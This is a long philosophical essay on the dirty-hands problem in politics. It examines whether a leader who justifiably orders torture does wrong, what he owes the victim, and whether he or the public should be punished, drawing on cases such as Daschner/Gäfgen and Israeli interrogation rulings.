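Nielsen (2007), in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, argues that a leader who chooses the lesser evil is not guilty of anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, the leader is naturally distressed because he broke a deep rule, but he is no more guilty than a careful driver whose car kills a child who sledged under it.

This simple theory accounts for the leader's distress, and for our relief at seeing it, without supposing that any wrong remains. It also blocks the argument that he must have done wrong because he ought to feel guilty. Guilt, as McConnell describes it, includes the belief that one has done wrong, so the argument is circular. Regret doesn't include that belief. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain, but she has not wronged him.

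The medic is a poor model for the leader because she hurts the soldier for his own sake, whereas the prisoner suffers for the sake of others. Nielsen's method also gives weight to considered judgements, the moral views that people still hold after reflection, and many people who have thought hard about the torture still believe that it wrongs the prisoner. Nielsen has explained why they might feel that way even if the belief were false, but he would also need a reason to think it is false.

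The absolutist agrees with Nielsen that nobody can be right to do wrong, but concludes that the leader must not give the order. If the ban on torture has no exceptions, a leader who obeys it has clean hands and one who breaks it is a criminal. Absolutists usually defend only a few such bans, and they still care about consequences wherever the bans do not apply. Coady adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that their opponents have absolute rules too. A utilitarian holds that we must always maximise good results, and many people are less sure of that than they are that torture is wrong. Absolutism is coherent and avoids the puzzle, but it requires the leader to let the bombs go off. Walzer thinks absolutists refuse to consider what a disaster would mean.

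Some philosophers see the conflict as one between morality and necessity. On their view, the order is morally wrong, but necessity sometimes overrides morality in determining what a leader should do. This view is also coherent, because the act is right by one standard and wrong by another. But "necessity" needs explaining, since the leader could refuse to give the order. His reason for giving it is that people in the apartment buildings will otherwise die, and that is a moral reason if anything is. The view may describe a ruler who tortures to save his regime, but it does not fit this case.

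Coady thinks threshold deontology leaves no room for dirty hands, though it may seem to be the theory best suited to them. W. D. Ross held that any duty can in principle yield to a weightier one, and that a person's actual duty is whatever the weighing determines. Coady argues that if the weighing permits killing an innocent person, the killing cannot also be wrong. At most, the killer may regret that his duties clashed. Yet Ross also thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should make it up to the person he let down. So an obligation to make amends can remain even after a correct weighing, and the question is whether it is evidence of a wrong.

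### The cabin and the dock

In 1978 Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who finds a locked cabin. He breaks a window, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Everyone agrees he may do this, and almost everyone agrees he must pay for it afterwards. Feinberg thought the hiker owes payment only because he infringed the owner's right, and that otherwise paying would be charity. Thomson likewise treats a duty to compensate as evidence of an earlier duty.

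A real case seems to support them. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. The captain signalled for a tug but could not get one, so the crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 worth of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court found that the captain had acted prudently but that the ship's owner still had to pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. It added that the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. Judge Lewis dissented, arguing that anyone who lets ships use his dock accepts the risk of storms.

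The shipowner should not save his own property and leave a neighbour to pay for the damage. This principle explains the distinction between what the crew did and what the storm did more simply than an appeal to rights does. On this view, the payment divides the cost of the storm fairly and does not show that anyone did wrong. The dock's owner could still demand it as his due, so Feinberg is mistaken to think that charity is the only alternative to an explanation based on rights.

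*Ploof v. Putnam* (1908) supports the same conclusion. A family had tied their boat to a private dock in a storm, and the owner's servant cast it off. The Vermont Supreme Court allowed the family to sue the owner. If a dock owner may not turn away a boat in a storm, then perhaps he has only a right to payment while the storm lasts, and a captain who pays would infringe no right. This is close to the specificationist's account, although Feinberg could answer that the owner keeps his full right but may not enforce it.

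People also make it up to others when nobody has a right at stake. McConnell takes an example from Simon Blackburn, in which a coach rightly picks Agnes for a team instead of Belinda, then encourages Belinda and gives her tips. The coach has not wronged Belinda, so Eggert seems wise not to rest her case on compensation.

When the person who acts gains nothing, the two explanations should give different answers about who owes the prisoner compensation. If it is owed for the benefit, the residents whose lives the order saved should pay, whereas if it is owed for the infringement, the leader should. But the leader acts in the public's name, and in practice the treasury would pay on either view, so the payment is little evidence for one explanation over the other.

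The cabin and dock cases prove only that a good reason for an act does not settle who should bear the resulting loss, and that a person can be entirely justified and still owe something. This refutes the view that a justified person never owes anything, but it does not establish Walzer's claim that a justified person can be guilty. Nobody thinks that the captain of the *Reynolds* was guilty of anything, and the matter was over once the dock's owners had received the $500. Tessman would probably call such losses negotiable, so even the best examples of owing compensation do little to illustrate a wrong that no payment can settle.

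A better test is what the victim should be told along with the money. If the hiker sends the cabin's owner a cheque, a letter of thanks would do as well as an apology, because a decent owner would have let him in. Now suppose that the tortured prisoner turns out to have known nothing about the bombs, and that the leader sends him a cheque and a letter of thanks. The letter would be an insult, because the prisoner neither accepted the risk of torture nor had a duty to accept it. The size of the harm does not explain the insult, since governments thank volunteers who accepted the risks of war and lost their legs. Nielsen could call the letter merely tactless, but he would then have to explain why an apology would not be.

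## Guilt, remorse and who should carry them

An apology to the prisoner would normally express a feeling as well as admit a wrong. Philosophers disagree about which feeling the leader ought to have, and a few doubt that it needs to be painful.

### What the leader might feel

*Regret* is the wish that something had not happened. A newspaper reader in a distant country can regret the torture without having had any part in it.

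Bernard Williams uses *agent-regret* to mean what people feel about harm they caused, even when they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child. Suppose the leader in the colonial capital merely has the prisoner moved to a safer jail, and the van crashes and cripples the prisoner. The leader has done nothing wrong, but because he sent the van, he will not feel quite the same as someone who reads about the crash in a newspaper.

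*Guilt* involves believing that one has done wrong. It would clearly suit the leader if he had ordered the torture to please his generals, knowing that the police had already found the bombs. *Shame* concerns the sort of person one is. The leader called torture abominable in his campaign speeches, and he may be ashamed to face the people who believed him. Shame may make him want to hide, whereas guilt gives him a reason to go to the prisoner.

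In Walzer's own story, the bombs are real and the leader is convinced that he must give the order. De Wijze (2005), in *Tragic-Remorse*, argues that regret, agent-regret and remorse do not fit this case. Regret would not reflect the seriousness of what the leader did to the prisoner. Agent-regret would fit only if he had merely caused the harm, like the lorry driver, and remorse would imply that he had no justification. *Tragic remorse* combines remorse for the wrong with an understanding that other people's evil forced the choice on him. The leader would give the same order again, but he feels that it has left a moral stain on him, and he wants to explain himself and repair what he can.

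Tessman thinks that guilt, shame or a more general anguish may be appropriate, depending on the case. She also draws on George Harris, who says that a person who gives up a lesser value for a greater one at least has the consolation of having chosen well. When the values cannot be compared, that consolation is missing, and Harris calls the result "reason's grief". Tessman denies that the leader's options can be compared, so she would have to say that the leader lacks this consolation.

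The feeling might also be appropriate for a leader who refuses to give the order, although Walzer counts him as innocent. Nick (2019) argues that anyone who faces a real dirty-hands choice gets dirty hands whatever they choose. If that is right, a leader who spares the prisoner should feel something like tragic remorse towards the people in the apartment buildings.

De Wijze later used tragic remorse as evidence that dirty hands exist, in *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?* (2022). *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a dissertation on moral dilemmas, takes nearly the opposite view, that a truly admirable person would not feel guilt or remorse after acting in one. Nielsen's reply to Walzer applies here too, so the feeling cannot settle this dispute. It can still be a good reason to ask whether somebody has a complaint.

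### Why guilt matters, and whether it must hurt

Walzer argues that a leader's willingness to acknowledge his guilt is "the only evidence he can offer us" that he is good enough for politics and not too good for it. A leader who never thought torture was wrong would have nothing to acknowledge.

Hare values guilt for a more practical reason. People often make mistakes when they calculate whether to break a rule, so it is useful if good people feel guilty even when breaking one is right. Walzer thinks this explanation undermines the feeling, because someone who accepts it believes he has done nothing wrong and will probably stop feeling guilty. He also objects that it encourages an innocent man to suffer for the general good, when his friends ought to be comforting him. So Walzer needs the leader who feels guilty to have actually done wrong, whether or not the feeling makes the next leader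 more careful.

The demand for painful feelings may also be self-defeating. Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, points out that if politics regularly requires dirty hands, a sensitive politician will either get used to them or leave. Tim Farron resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying that he was torn between living as a faithful Christian and leading a party. Politicians who stay and grow numb may lose sight of the difference between a necessary wrong and sleaze. Joe Wiinikka-Lydon's *Dirty Virtue* raises the related worry that the guilt itself may damage a politician's judgement and character.

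Tillyris instead proposes a politician who accepts his dirty hands calmly and may even enjoy politics. His model is Sartre's Hoederer, who lies when he must and does not agonise over it. Hoederer went into politics knowing what it involves, so he wants to do what his office requires. For Tillyris, the dangerous character is the young purist Hugo, who would rather see bloodshed than let the party compromise with its rivals.

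Tillyris also disputes the assumption that inner conflict has to hurt. People tend to think a divided mind is malfunctioning, and that malfunctions are painful. He traces this idea to Plato, who thought a healthy soul is harmonious. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire sided with Heraclitus instead and regarded conflict as a normal part of life, even a source of vitality. Hampshire described experienced politicians as having "guilty knowledge", which Tillyris distinguishes from guilty feelings. The leader could know that he wronged the prisoner without being troubled by guilt.

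I think this is a good argument against demanding anguish, but Tillyris's main historical example is weak. He presents Churchill as aware of the moral cost of bombing German cities yet untroubled by it. In a note, however, he quotes Alex Bellamy's judgement that nothing indicates Churchill had moral concerns about the bombing when it began. If Bellamy is right, Churchill may have been calm because he saw nothing wrong. Dirty-hands theorists fear this attitude, and an observer could not distinguish it from the one Tillyris admires.

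### How anyone could tell

A leader who shows anguish may be acting, so his feelings are as hard to judge as a calm leader's. When a politician says that nobody can know how much he suffers in doing his duty, Walzer suspects "either masochism or hypocrisy or both". Walzer wants the suffering to have some social expression and some social limit, because nobody should want rulers who think their souls are already lost.

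Walzer, though, counts the willingness to acknowledge and bear guilt as evidence, and people can show that willingness by what they do. The leader could disclose the order before a journalist does. This is better evidence than an apology after a leak, which a politician without remorse would also make. He could say "I had this man tortured, and I wronged him" rather than "I regret that this was necessary," which a newspaper reader could say just as well. He could also turn down praise for the order and open the files, even where they show that he ignored a possible alternative.

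A cynical leader could also admit publicly to what he ordered if he thought it would benefit him. The prisoner harmed by the order could still use that admission against the state, whatever the leader felt. A leader who weeps in private but keeps the order secret gives the prisoner nothing. Walzer mentions a fourth-century bishop, Basil of Caesarea, who suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps abstain from communion for three years because their hands were unclean. This penance did not require anyone to find out how the soldiers felt.

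### The citizens behind the leader

The leader gave the order in the public's name, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson asked whether the public therefore shares his dirty hands. Archard (2013), in *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, complained that philosophers had said little about this question. He regards citizens as the ultimate authors of what their government does.

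Kirby (2023), in *The Institutional Laundry*, separates two arguments for shared guilt that other writers tend to conflate. On the first, the politician is the public's agent, like a lawyer acting for a client, and the public is responsible for whatever it authorised. Neil Levy makes an argument of this kind: everybody knows politics is often dirty, so in electing politicians we ask them to get their hands dirty for us. On the second, citizens are accomplices, who need not authorise anything but knowingly help the government stay in power. De Wijze (2014), in *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*, defended democratic dirty hands, and he later argued that citizens are accessories who must contribute to the victims' reparations.

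The agency argument fits the colonial case badly. The voters chose a man who denounced torture and promised peace, so they can hardly have instructed him to torture anyone. Levy would have to say that they also told him to protect the public and understood that this might involve torture.

The people in the apartment buildings gained most from the order, but they live in a colony and may have had no vote. I don't see how they could be guilty just because somebody saved their lives without asking them.

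Jeremy Waldron has suggested that people can dirty their hands simply by sharing a polity with others. On this view, even citizens who voted against the leader would have dirty hands, since they still obey his government and pay for it. But if living under a government is enough to make someone guilty, hardly anybody could avoid guilt except by emigrating.

### Can an institution keep the public clean?

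Kirby gives the most developed argument that citizens can keep their hands clean. His example is CICIG, an anti-corruption commission that Guatemala and the United Nations set up in 2007. By 2017 it had helped bring more than 120 cases, and 70 per cent of Guatemalans had confidence in it. It had promised to be independent of politics, but the president had to renew its mandate every two years. In January 2017 its investigators found evidence that President Jimmy Morales's son and brother had misappropriated about $14,000. If the commission pursued the case, Morales would probably try to close it down.

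Kirby imagines two ways the commissioner, Iván Velásquez, might have dropped the case. In one, he and his senior colleagues secretly agree to drop it. This becomes the commission's decision, so the commission has dirty hands, and on the agency argument the public does too. In the other, Velásquez stalls the case by himself, inventing delays and misleading his colleagues. He has exceeded his authority, so he alone bears the guilt even though the public benefits, which Kirby calls laundering.

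The laundering works only if the commission has taken reasonable care to prevent such conduct and disciplines Velásquez once it finds out. Otherwise it is negligent or has approved the act afterwards. Kirby rejects the charge of complicity for a similar reason. Citizens who support a well-run institution support its safeguards against wrongdoing, and only accept a risk that some official will evade them.

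Velásquez went ahead with the investigation. The police arrested the president's relatives, Morales refused to renew the mandate, and the commission closed. Kirby thinks it might have been more praiseworthy for Velásquez to halt the case alone.

Kirby's argument works for an official acting alone, but the leader in the colonial capital orders an interrogator through the government's own chain of command, just as Velásquez would have worked through the government by calling a meeting. Kirby could reply that the law forbids torture, so the leader had no authority to order it. But then the state must disown the order and discipline him, and Walzer doubts that anyone will. A public that learns about the torture and cheers has approved it.

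It is also too convenient for a public to rely on officials to break a rule and then condemn them for it. Kirby allows that citizens may even think it desirable for an official to break the rule, but he denies that this makes them complicit. I think he is right about citizens who merely foresee that some official will break it. But if they hope for it, and would be angry with an official who obeyed, their support for the rule is mostly insincere.

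Thompson hesitates to extend guilt for secret acts to the public, because citizens cannot control what they don't know about. They may therefore have clean hands when the torture happens, but dirty them later if they read about it in the newspapers and do nothing.

Citizens would still have to help pay compensation even if their own hands were clean. Kirby distinguishes being to blame for a wrong from being liable to repair it, as an insurer must pay for a doctor's negligence without being at fault. Karl Jaspers made a comparable distinction after the Second World War. Bocconi University's *its our fault too* summarizes his view as holding that every citizen bears political guilt for the acts of the state, while legal guilt is always personal. So a citizen who voted against the leader can owe taxes towards the prisoner's compensation without owing him a personal apology. Those who elected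 the leader should also ask at the next election what he has admitted, and should not vote for him *because* he was tough enough to torture.

### The people who carried out the order

The interrogator carried out the torture. He did not choose the policy and may have known less than the leader about the bombs, but he could perhaps have refused. Unlike a member of Walzer's firing squad, who may have fired a blank, he knows what he did.

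Psychologists use the term *moral injury* for lasting harm of this kind. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues attributed it to committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. Wiinikka-Lydon applies the idea to people with dirty hands, who may feel that they can no longer even try to be good.

Most of the evidence comes from soldiers. Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) examined screening data on about 2,800 American soldiers back from Iraq, 40 per cent of whom reported killing someone or being responsible for a killing. Killing predicted symptoms of post-traumatic stress, alcohol abuse and anger, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat the soldiers had seen. Blair Wisco and colleagues (2017) surveyed American combat veterans. About 11 per cent reported transgressions of their own, about a quarter reported transgressions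 by others, and about a quarter reported betrayal, which can include betrayal by their leaders.

These studies measured people's reported experiences and symptoms, not whether anyone had done wrong, and most of the killings were presumably lawful acts of war. The studies therefore cannot show whether an interrogator with nightmares is guilty. They do suggest that acting under orders does not reliably protect people from distress.

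Friends and doctors should not comfort the interrogator by telling him that he only followed orders, though they will be tempted to. Tessman's *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, warns against this kind of comfort. People who could not avoid a serious wrong are neither simply culpable nor simply innocent, and it is hard to support them without denying the responsibility they do have. The interrogator may have had more choice than the people she describes, so the warning applies even more strongly to him. If he wants to apologise to the prisoner, his superiors should not stop him to protect themselves.

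The leader also has duties to the interrogator, and above all should have let him refuse the order. The leader should say publicly that the order was his own, so that the blame does not fall on the most junior person involved. The state should pay for the interrogator's treatment for as long as he needs it.

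## Punishment and public accounting for justified wrongs

Even if the leader says publicly that he ordered the torture and wronged the prisoner, the public still has to decide whether to punish him. Walzer thinks it should, because someone who commits a definite crime should face a definite penalty. Punishment would confirm the public's sense that the act was wrong and make politicians more careful. It would also end the leader's guilt, because Walzer thinks a leader who has been punished has clean hands again, "or as clean as human hands can ever be".

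### What Machiavelli, Weber and Camus would make him pay

Machiavelli's politician risks losing only power and glory. Romulus murdered his brother and Numa lied to his people, but they succeeded, and successful founders win lasting praise. A prince who does bad things badly gets no reward, however good his intentions. He therefore suffers for failing but never for the crime itself. Walzer objects that this leaves only prudence to limit what the prince will do.

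Weber's politician is punished by his own suffering, which lasts for the rest of his life. His crimes are therefore limited only by how much suffering he can bear, when they should be limited by how much the public can bear. On this account, a leader who could live with having ten prisoners tortured would have no reason to stop at one.

Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* (1949) is about Russian terrorists who kill for their cause under the tsars and expect to be executed for it. They admit that they are criminals but think nobody can reproach them, because they are ready to die for having killed. Execution ends their guilt, and they die happy. Walzer finds this view the most attractive of the three he considers, because it makes people imagine a penalty that fits the crime and so examine the crime closely. He also finds it extreme. In a preface, Camus wrote that anyone who goes beyond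 the limits of political action must "at least" accept death, and Walzer wonders what more Camus could have wanted.

An assassin's readiness to die is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people, including suicide bombers, can be wrong about whether a killing was necessary. Camus seems to have seen this problem, because his hero, Kaliayev, refuses to throw his bomb at the Grand Duke's carriage when he sees children inside.

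### Civil disobedience

Walzer recommends a milder version of Camus's idea and explains it by comparing the assassins to people who practise civil disobedience. A protester might block a road outside a weapons factory, wait for the police and go to jail without complaint. Like the assassins, she breaks a rule because she thinks she should, and she accepts the consequences.

But the state punishes the protester, who breaks its law for a moral reason. Usually nobody punishes a leader who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state, largely because he acts in an official capacity. Walzer says that if someone enforced moral rules against officials, dirty hands would be no problem, because we could honour the leader for the good he did and punish him for the bad. But Walzer sees no authority that could do this except a priest. He therefore leaves enforcement to citizens, who can keep arguing for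 the rules and try to deny power to the worst offenders.

Walzer's worry that no one punishes officials who do wrong for reasons of state is too pessimistic about the law. Torture is a crime in most countries, and courts do sometimes try officials for ordering it. His worry is more convincing as a point about who has the standing to punish. Prosecutors often serve the same government as the accused, and citizens who welcomed the order are badly placed to condemn the official who gave it.

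Finding a judge willing to punish a leader wouldn't settle whether the leader should be punished. In *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'*, his main paper on the subject, de Wijze (2012) treats who should punish as a practical question that arises only after someone has explained why the leader should be punished at all.

### Why punishment seems unfair

If citizens wanted the leader to give the order, jailing him for it punishes him for doing what they wanted. But if they do nothing, they treat him as if he had wronged nobody, and his guilt has no consequences outside his own mind.

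De Wijze argues that the usual theories of punishment do not help. Consequentialists punish to prevent similar acts, but in a genuine case we would want the leader to do the same again. Retributivists punish people because they deserve it, but this leader did what he ought to have done, for the right reasons, so punishing him looks much like punishing an innocent man. Others think punishment communicates disapproval, but his punishment would also have to express gratitude, and de Wijze quotes the philosopher Neil Levy's question: "what punishment is also an expression of our honouring attitude?" Walzer draws on all three theories at different points, and says only that we would punish the leader for the same reasons as anyone else.

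De Wijze dismisses deterrence too quickly. A leader about to order torture cannot be sure that his case is genuine, and neither can his advisers. A penalty that discouraged torture in both genuine and mistaken cases might still do more good than harm if mistakes are common. The real difficulty is fairness. A leader who was right would go to prison to make others think harder, and using him this way for other people's benefit is close to what was wrong with torturing the prisoner.

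### Levy's case against punishment

In *Punishing the dirty*, Levy (2006) accepts that people can have dirty hands but rejects punishing them. According to de Wijze, one of Levy's arguments is that anyone who punishes for the sake of good results is committed to consequentialism in general, and on a consequentialist view the leader did nothing wrong. This argument isn't persuasive, because a judge can want her sentences to deter crime without believing that only results matter.

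Levy's better argument separates doing wrong from deserving blame. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because a factory mislabelled the bottle does wrong but does not deserve blame. Levy holds that nobody deserves blame he could not have avoided. The leader would be to blame for the deaths if he refused to order the torture, and for the torture if he ordered it. Because he could not avoid blame either way, Levy concludes that he is blameless and that punishing him would be unjust. Tamar Meisels agrees, calling it "simply wrong", rather than a paradox, to punish someone who acted in good faith and with proper caution.

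The argument works only if the leader would have been to blame for refusing. Walzer counts a leader who refuses as innocent, so on his view the leader could have avoided guilt. Walzer also notes that the politicians in his examples chose a career in which such decisions arise. He thinks people probably have a right to stay out of positions where they might have to do terrible things, and the leader gave up that right. Levy could reply that a country needs someone to hold the office, and that punishing decent people for doing what it requires will leave it to people who expect to escape punishment.

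In place of punishment, Levy wants society to confront what happened and to compensate the victims in the name of everyone who shares responsibility. De Wijze objects that this is vague, because Levy does not say whether the tortured prisoner is owed his freedom, an apology, money or all of these.

### De Wijze's case for punishment

De Wijze offers three justifications of his own. The first, which he calls *catharsis*, is that punishment lets the leader do penance in public, so that others can forgive him and he can rejoin the community. He adapts this from the legal scholar Stephen Garvey, who describes how an ordinary offender atones by repenting, apologising, making reparation and doing penance. Only penance applies easily to the leader, who cannot fully repent because that would mean resolving never to do such a thing again.

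Catharsis better explains why a leader might ask for a penalty than why a court should impose one against his will. If he feels no guilt, prison cannot relieve it. De Wijze insists that the penalty must be a real burden to work as penance, but a leader can take on such a burden himself by resigning.

His second justification is *recognition of the evil suffered*. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that a serious wrong lies in what it does to the victim as well as in the act and the wrongdoer's character. By punishing the leader, the public acknowledges that the prisoner's humanity matters, even if he planted the bombs. This is the best of the three justifications because it gives the prisoner something. However, de Wijze reports an objection to communicative theories of punishment that also applies here. A public finding of fact and a sincere apology might convey the same message,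 so it is unclear why punishment is needed.

The third is *causal responsibility*. Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father or that the woman he married was his mother, yet he blinded himself and went into exile. De Wijze concludes that a person can deserve punishment for terrible things that he did not intend. But Oedipus punished himself, and few people would want a court to punish him or to jail Bernard Williams's blameless lorry driver. The comparison is also odd because the leader did intend the torture.

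De Wijze allows many kinds of penalty, including criminal trial, electoral defeat, social ostracism, removal from office and resignation. He asks that the penalty be proportionate and not cruel, and that whoever sets it have more discretion than with ordinary crimes. This flexibility makes his view easier to accept, because if Levy is right, losing office is a much smaller injustice than a long prison sentence.

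### Who punishes the punishers

Walzer ends his article by saying that we cannot punish the leader "without getting our own hands dirty", and that we must then find a way to accept a penalty ourselves. De Wijze (2018), in *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, admitted that this worried him, six years after he had defended punishment. If punishing a leader who did right is itself a justified wrong, someone must punish the punishers, and someone else must punish them, without end.

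De Wijze discusses the problem through Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. A sailor strikes and accidentally kills an officer who has falsely accused him, and Captain Vere has the sailor hanged. De Wijze thinks that Vere's decision was justified but also a grave injustice, so Vere dirtied his hands by punishing the sailor. The philosopher Leo Zaibert goes further, holding that no punisher is ever fully innocent, because punishing means making someone suffer. Zaibert (2023) also wants to separate dirty hands from politics. De Wijze resists Zaibert's view, because "innocence" would mean very little if people lost it by issuing parking fines. He suggests that only punishments above some threshold of seriousness dirty the punisher's hands, but he leaves the regress unsolved.

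Camus's assassins suggest one way to stop the regress of punishment. If a leader pleads guilty and accepts a moderate sentence, he has arguably given up his complaint against the people who impose it, and they do him no wrong that calls for another punishment. This would not satisfy Levy, since a court should not jail an innocent man just because he volunteers. The argument is more plausible for resignation, which needs no punisher.

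### Public shaming

Citizens who cannot or will not prosecute the leader can still condemn him publicly, even if he broke no law. But Coady argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if all citizens share the guilt, as many dirty-hands theorists believe, it is "massively hypocritical" to single out one person for shaming while everyone else enjoys the benefits. He makes the same objection to legal punishment. The objection has less force against citizens who opposed the order, and the public could answer it by admitting its own part and paying for the victim's care.

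Shaming also lacks the limits that Walzer wanted. A crowd turns on an official without hearing evidence, and nobody declares that he has suffered enough. The result depends on his popularity as much as on what he did, so a leader who tortures a hated prisoner may be applauded. Rodogno's *Shame, Guilt, and Punishment* examines how shaming penalties are connected with shame, guilt and perhaps humiliation. The difference matters because a humiliated leader may hide or grow bitter without facing the prisoner.

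An official inquiry that names those responsible and publishes its evidence would avoid some of these faults. It would give the prisoner a finding that he was wronged and the leader a chance to answer.

### The Frankfurt kidnapping

In 2002 a law student named Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler, the son of a Frankfurt banker, and demanded a ransom. The police arrested Gäfgen after he collected the money. Eggert recounts that Gäfgen refused to say where the boy was even after hours of interrogation, and that Wolfgang Daschner, Frankfurt's deputy police chief, feared the child would soon die. Four days after the kidnapping, Daschner ordered his subordinates to threaten Gäfgen with torture.

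An officer told Gäfgen that he would suffer great pain if he did not talk. Gäfgen gave in within minutes and led the police to the body of the boy, Jakob. He had killed Jakob on the day of the kidnapping, before he collected the ransom, so the threat could not have saved the boy.

Daschner recorded his order in the police file that day. In December 2004 the Frankfurt Regional Court convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting a subordinate to commit it. German law recognises a defence of *necessity*, under which an act that averts an imminent danger is lawful if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. The court rejected this defence because the German constitution declares human dignity inviolable. It held that nobody may weigh a prisoner's dignity against anything else, even the life of a child.

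The sentence was much milder than this reasoning might suggest. The court set a fine of €10,800 for Daschner but suspended it, so he would have to pay only if he offended again. It took into account that both men had wanted only to save the boy and had acted under great strain.

The court never held that Daschner was right, so the outcome only resembles Walzer's wish to honour and punish the same person. As de Wijze notes, criminal law theory does not allow an act to be both justified and punishable. A full justification leads to acquittal, and an excuse leads to a lighter sentence or none. The judges therefore took an absolutist view of the act and showed their sympathy for Daschner through the sentence. Daschner was honest about what he had done, but he defended it as lawful, whereas Walzer's leader admits to a crime.

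On Walzer's view, Daschner would have been just as guilty if the police had found the boy alive. The court's reasoning about dignity would also have been the same, but a conviction for a threat that had saved a child would have been much harder to defend in public.

Gäfgen, who was serving a life sentence for the murder, took his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), its Grand Chamber ruled by eleven votes to six that Germany had violated the ban on inhuman treatment, which allows no exception even to save a life. It found the threat fell short of torture. It also criticised the German response, because the suspended fines were almost token and Daschner had since become head of another police authority. The court let the murder conviction stand, however, since Gäfgen had confessed again at his trial.

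In 2011 a German court ordered the state to pay Gäfgen €3,000 in compensation, and an appeal court upheld the award the next year. Walzer's remark about the captured rebel applies to Gäfgen too, because a man can deserve severe punishment without deserving torture, though many people will find it repellent that a child's murderer received money for being threatened. The award was also close to what Levy recommends, since the public paid for a wrong that an official had done in its name.

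### Necessity as a defence in Israel

Israel's internal security service used interrogation methods that included violently shaking terrorism suspects and tying them, hooded, to low, tilted chairs while loud music played. In 1987, an official commission led by the former judge Moshe Landau approved "moderate" physical pressure, relying partly on the criminal defence of necessity. In *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. State of Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that the service had no authority to use these methods.

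Under Israeli law, a person may escape criminal liability for an act that was immediately necessary to save someone from serious harm when there was no other way. The court's president, Aharon Barak, accepted that an interrogator who had used force to find a ticking bomb might plead this defence at his trial. But he held that the government could not use the defence to issue instructions authorising force in advance. Only a statute could authorise that, and the constitution would limit what the statute could allow.

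### What each arrangement costs

Under the Israeli arrangement, the interrogator acts at his own risk. This should make him reluctant to use force unless he is very sure, but it may also make him hesitate when there really is a bomb. If a court accepts his plea, he is acquitted, and the prisoner may never hear a court say that he was wronged. The arrangement also depends on prosecutors. Barak said that the attorney general could issue guidelines on when he would not prosecute, and such guidelines can restore some of the assurance that the court had denied interrogators. Over the next two decades, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel counted more than a thousand complaints against interrogators, none of which led to an indictment.

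The German arrangement gives the victim a clear verdict and leaves no doubt about the rule. But if the sentence is always suspended, the next police chief can predict this and may decide that a conviction without a penalty is acceptable. Judges could prevent this by imposing full sentences, but then an official who had saved a child would go to prison alongside people who tortured out of cruelty, unless the government pardoned him or the legislature approved his act. A country that followed Levy and punished nobody would spare that official, but it would also spare one who tortured the wrong man, unless it held a trial or inquiry to tell them apart.

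## Breaking the law first and seeking approval afterwards

In *Chaos and Rules*, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) argues that officials may break the law when they believe that nothing else will protect the nation, provided they openly admit it. The public then decides what happens to them. His proposal would let a country approve an official's crime after the event without first weakening the law.

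Gross calls this the *extra-legal measures model*. He starts from Walzer's leader, who does what the emergency requires and admits that it is wrong. Gross objects that Walzer and Weber both stop there, and he asks when such a leader could also escape legal liability. He answers that the leader can do so only if the public explicitly approves the particular act afterwards.

### The procedure

Gross imagines that the police are holding a woman who has hidden a bomb in a shopping mall. They are certain of her guilt and certain that only torture will make her talk in time. He expects them to torture her whatever the law says. As things stand, they would probably deny it afterwards, call it something milder than torture, or plead necessity. They might also ask a judge for a warrant in advance.

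Under the model, the ban on torture has no exceptions, so the police commit a crime by torturing her. They must then publicly admit what they did and give their reasons. If the public rejects those reasons, the officers may have to resign, or face prosecution and a lawsuit. If it accepts them, the legislature can pass an *act of indemnity*, which shields officials from liability for something they have already done. Prosecutors can also decline to bring charges, a jury can refuse to convict, or the president can issue a pardon. Gross also counts re-electing a president who personally authorised torture as approval, if the torture was a major issue in the campaign. If the public does nothing, the officers remain liable.

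Approval may spare the officers punishment without making the torture lawful, and the woman may still be entitled to compensation. Foreign courts could also try the officers, since international law allows no exception to the ban on torture.

Gross borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between the "obvious question" of what to do and the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrong. The officers have to think about both questions, but the public has the final say on both.

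Gross leaves open which circumstances justify breaking the law. He also limits the article to violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorism, so it does not cover a government that seals off a valley to contain a virus.

### Why he would leave the law alone

A government could instead apply its ordinary law strictly throughout the emergency. Gross thinks this is naive or hypocritical, because governments under serious threat do not let the law stop them. Or it could adapt the law through special statutes or generous readings by judges, but Gross worries that the adaptations outlive the emergency. He cites a pattern from Ireland, where the legislature gave the police special powers against terrorists and the police stretched them. The courts and the public accepted this, and the police began using the powers on ordinary criminals. Eventually the legislature wrote the powers into the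 ordinary criminal law.

Nobody can cite an admitted crime in court as authority for the next one. Gross takes this argument partly from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the case in which the Supreme Court upheld the removal of people of Japanese ancestry from the American West Coast. Jackson did not expect generals to keep within the Constitution in wartime, but he thought it much worse for judges to rewrite the Constitution to suit the generals. He argued that a military order usually ends with the emergency, while a ruling that approves it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official to use.

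Gross concedes that an admitted breach can still set a political precedent. He also thinks his model frees judges to read rights broadly, since they know that an official can break the law if a real catastrophe threatens. The benefit to the prisoner is doubtful, because a right that judges define broadly because they expect officials to break it in a crisis protects her less than it seems to.

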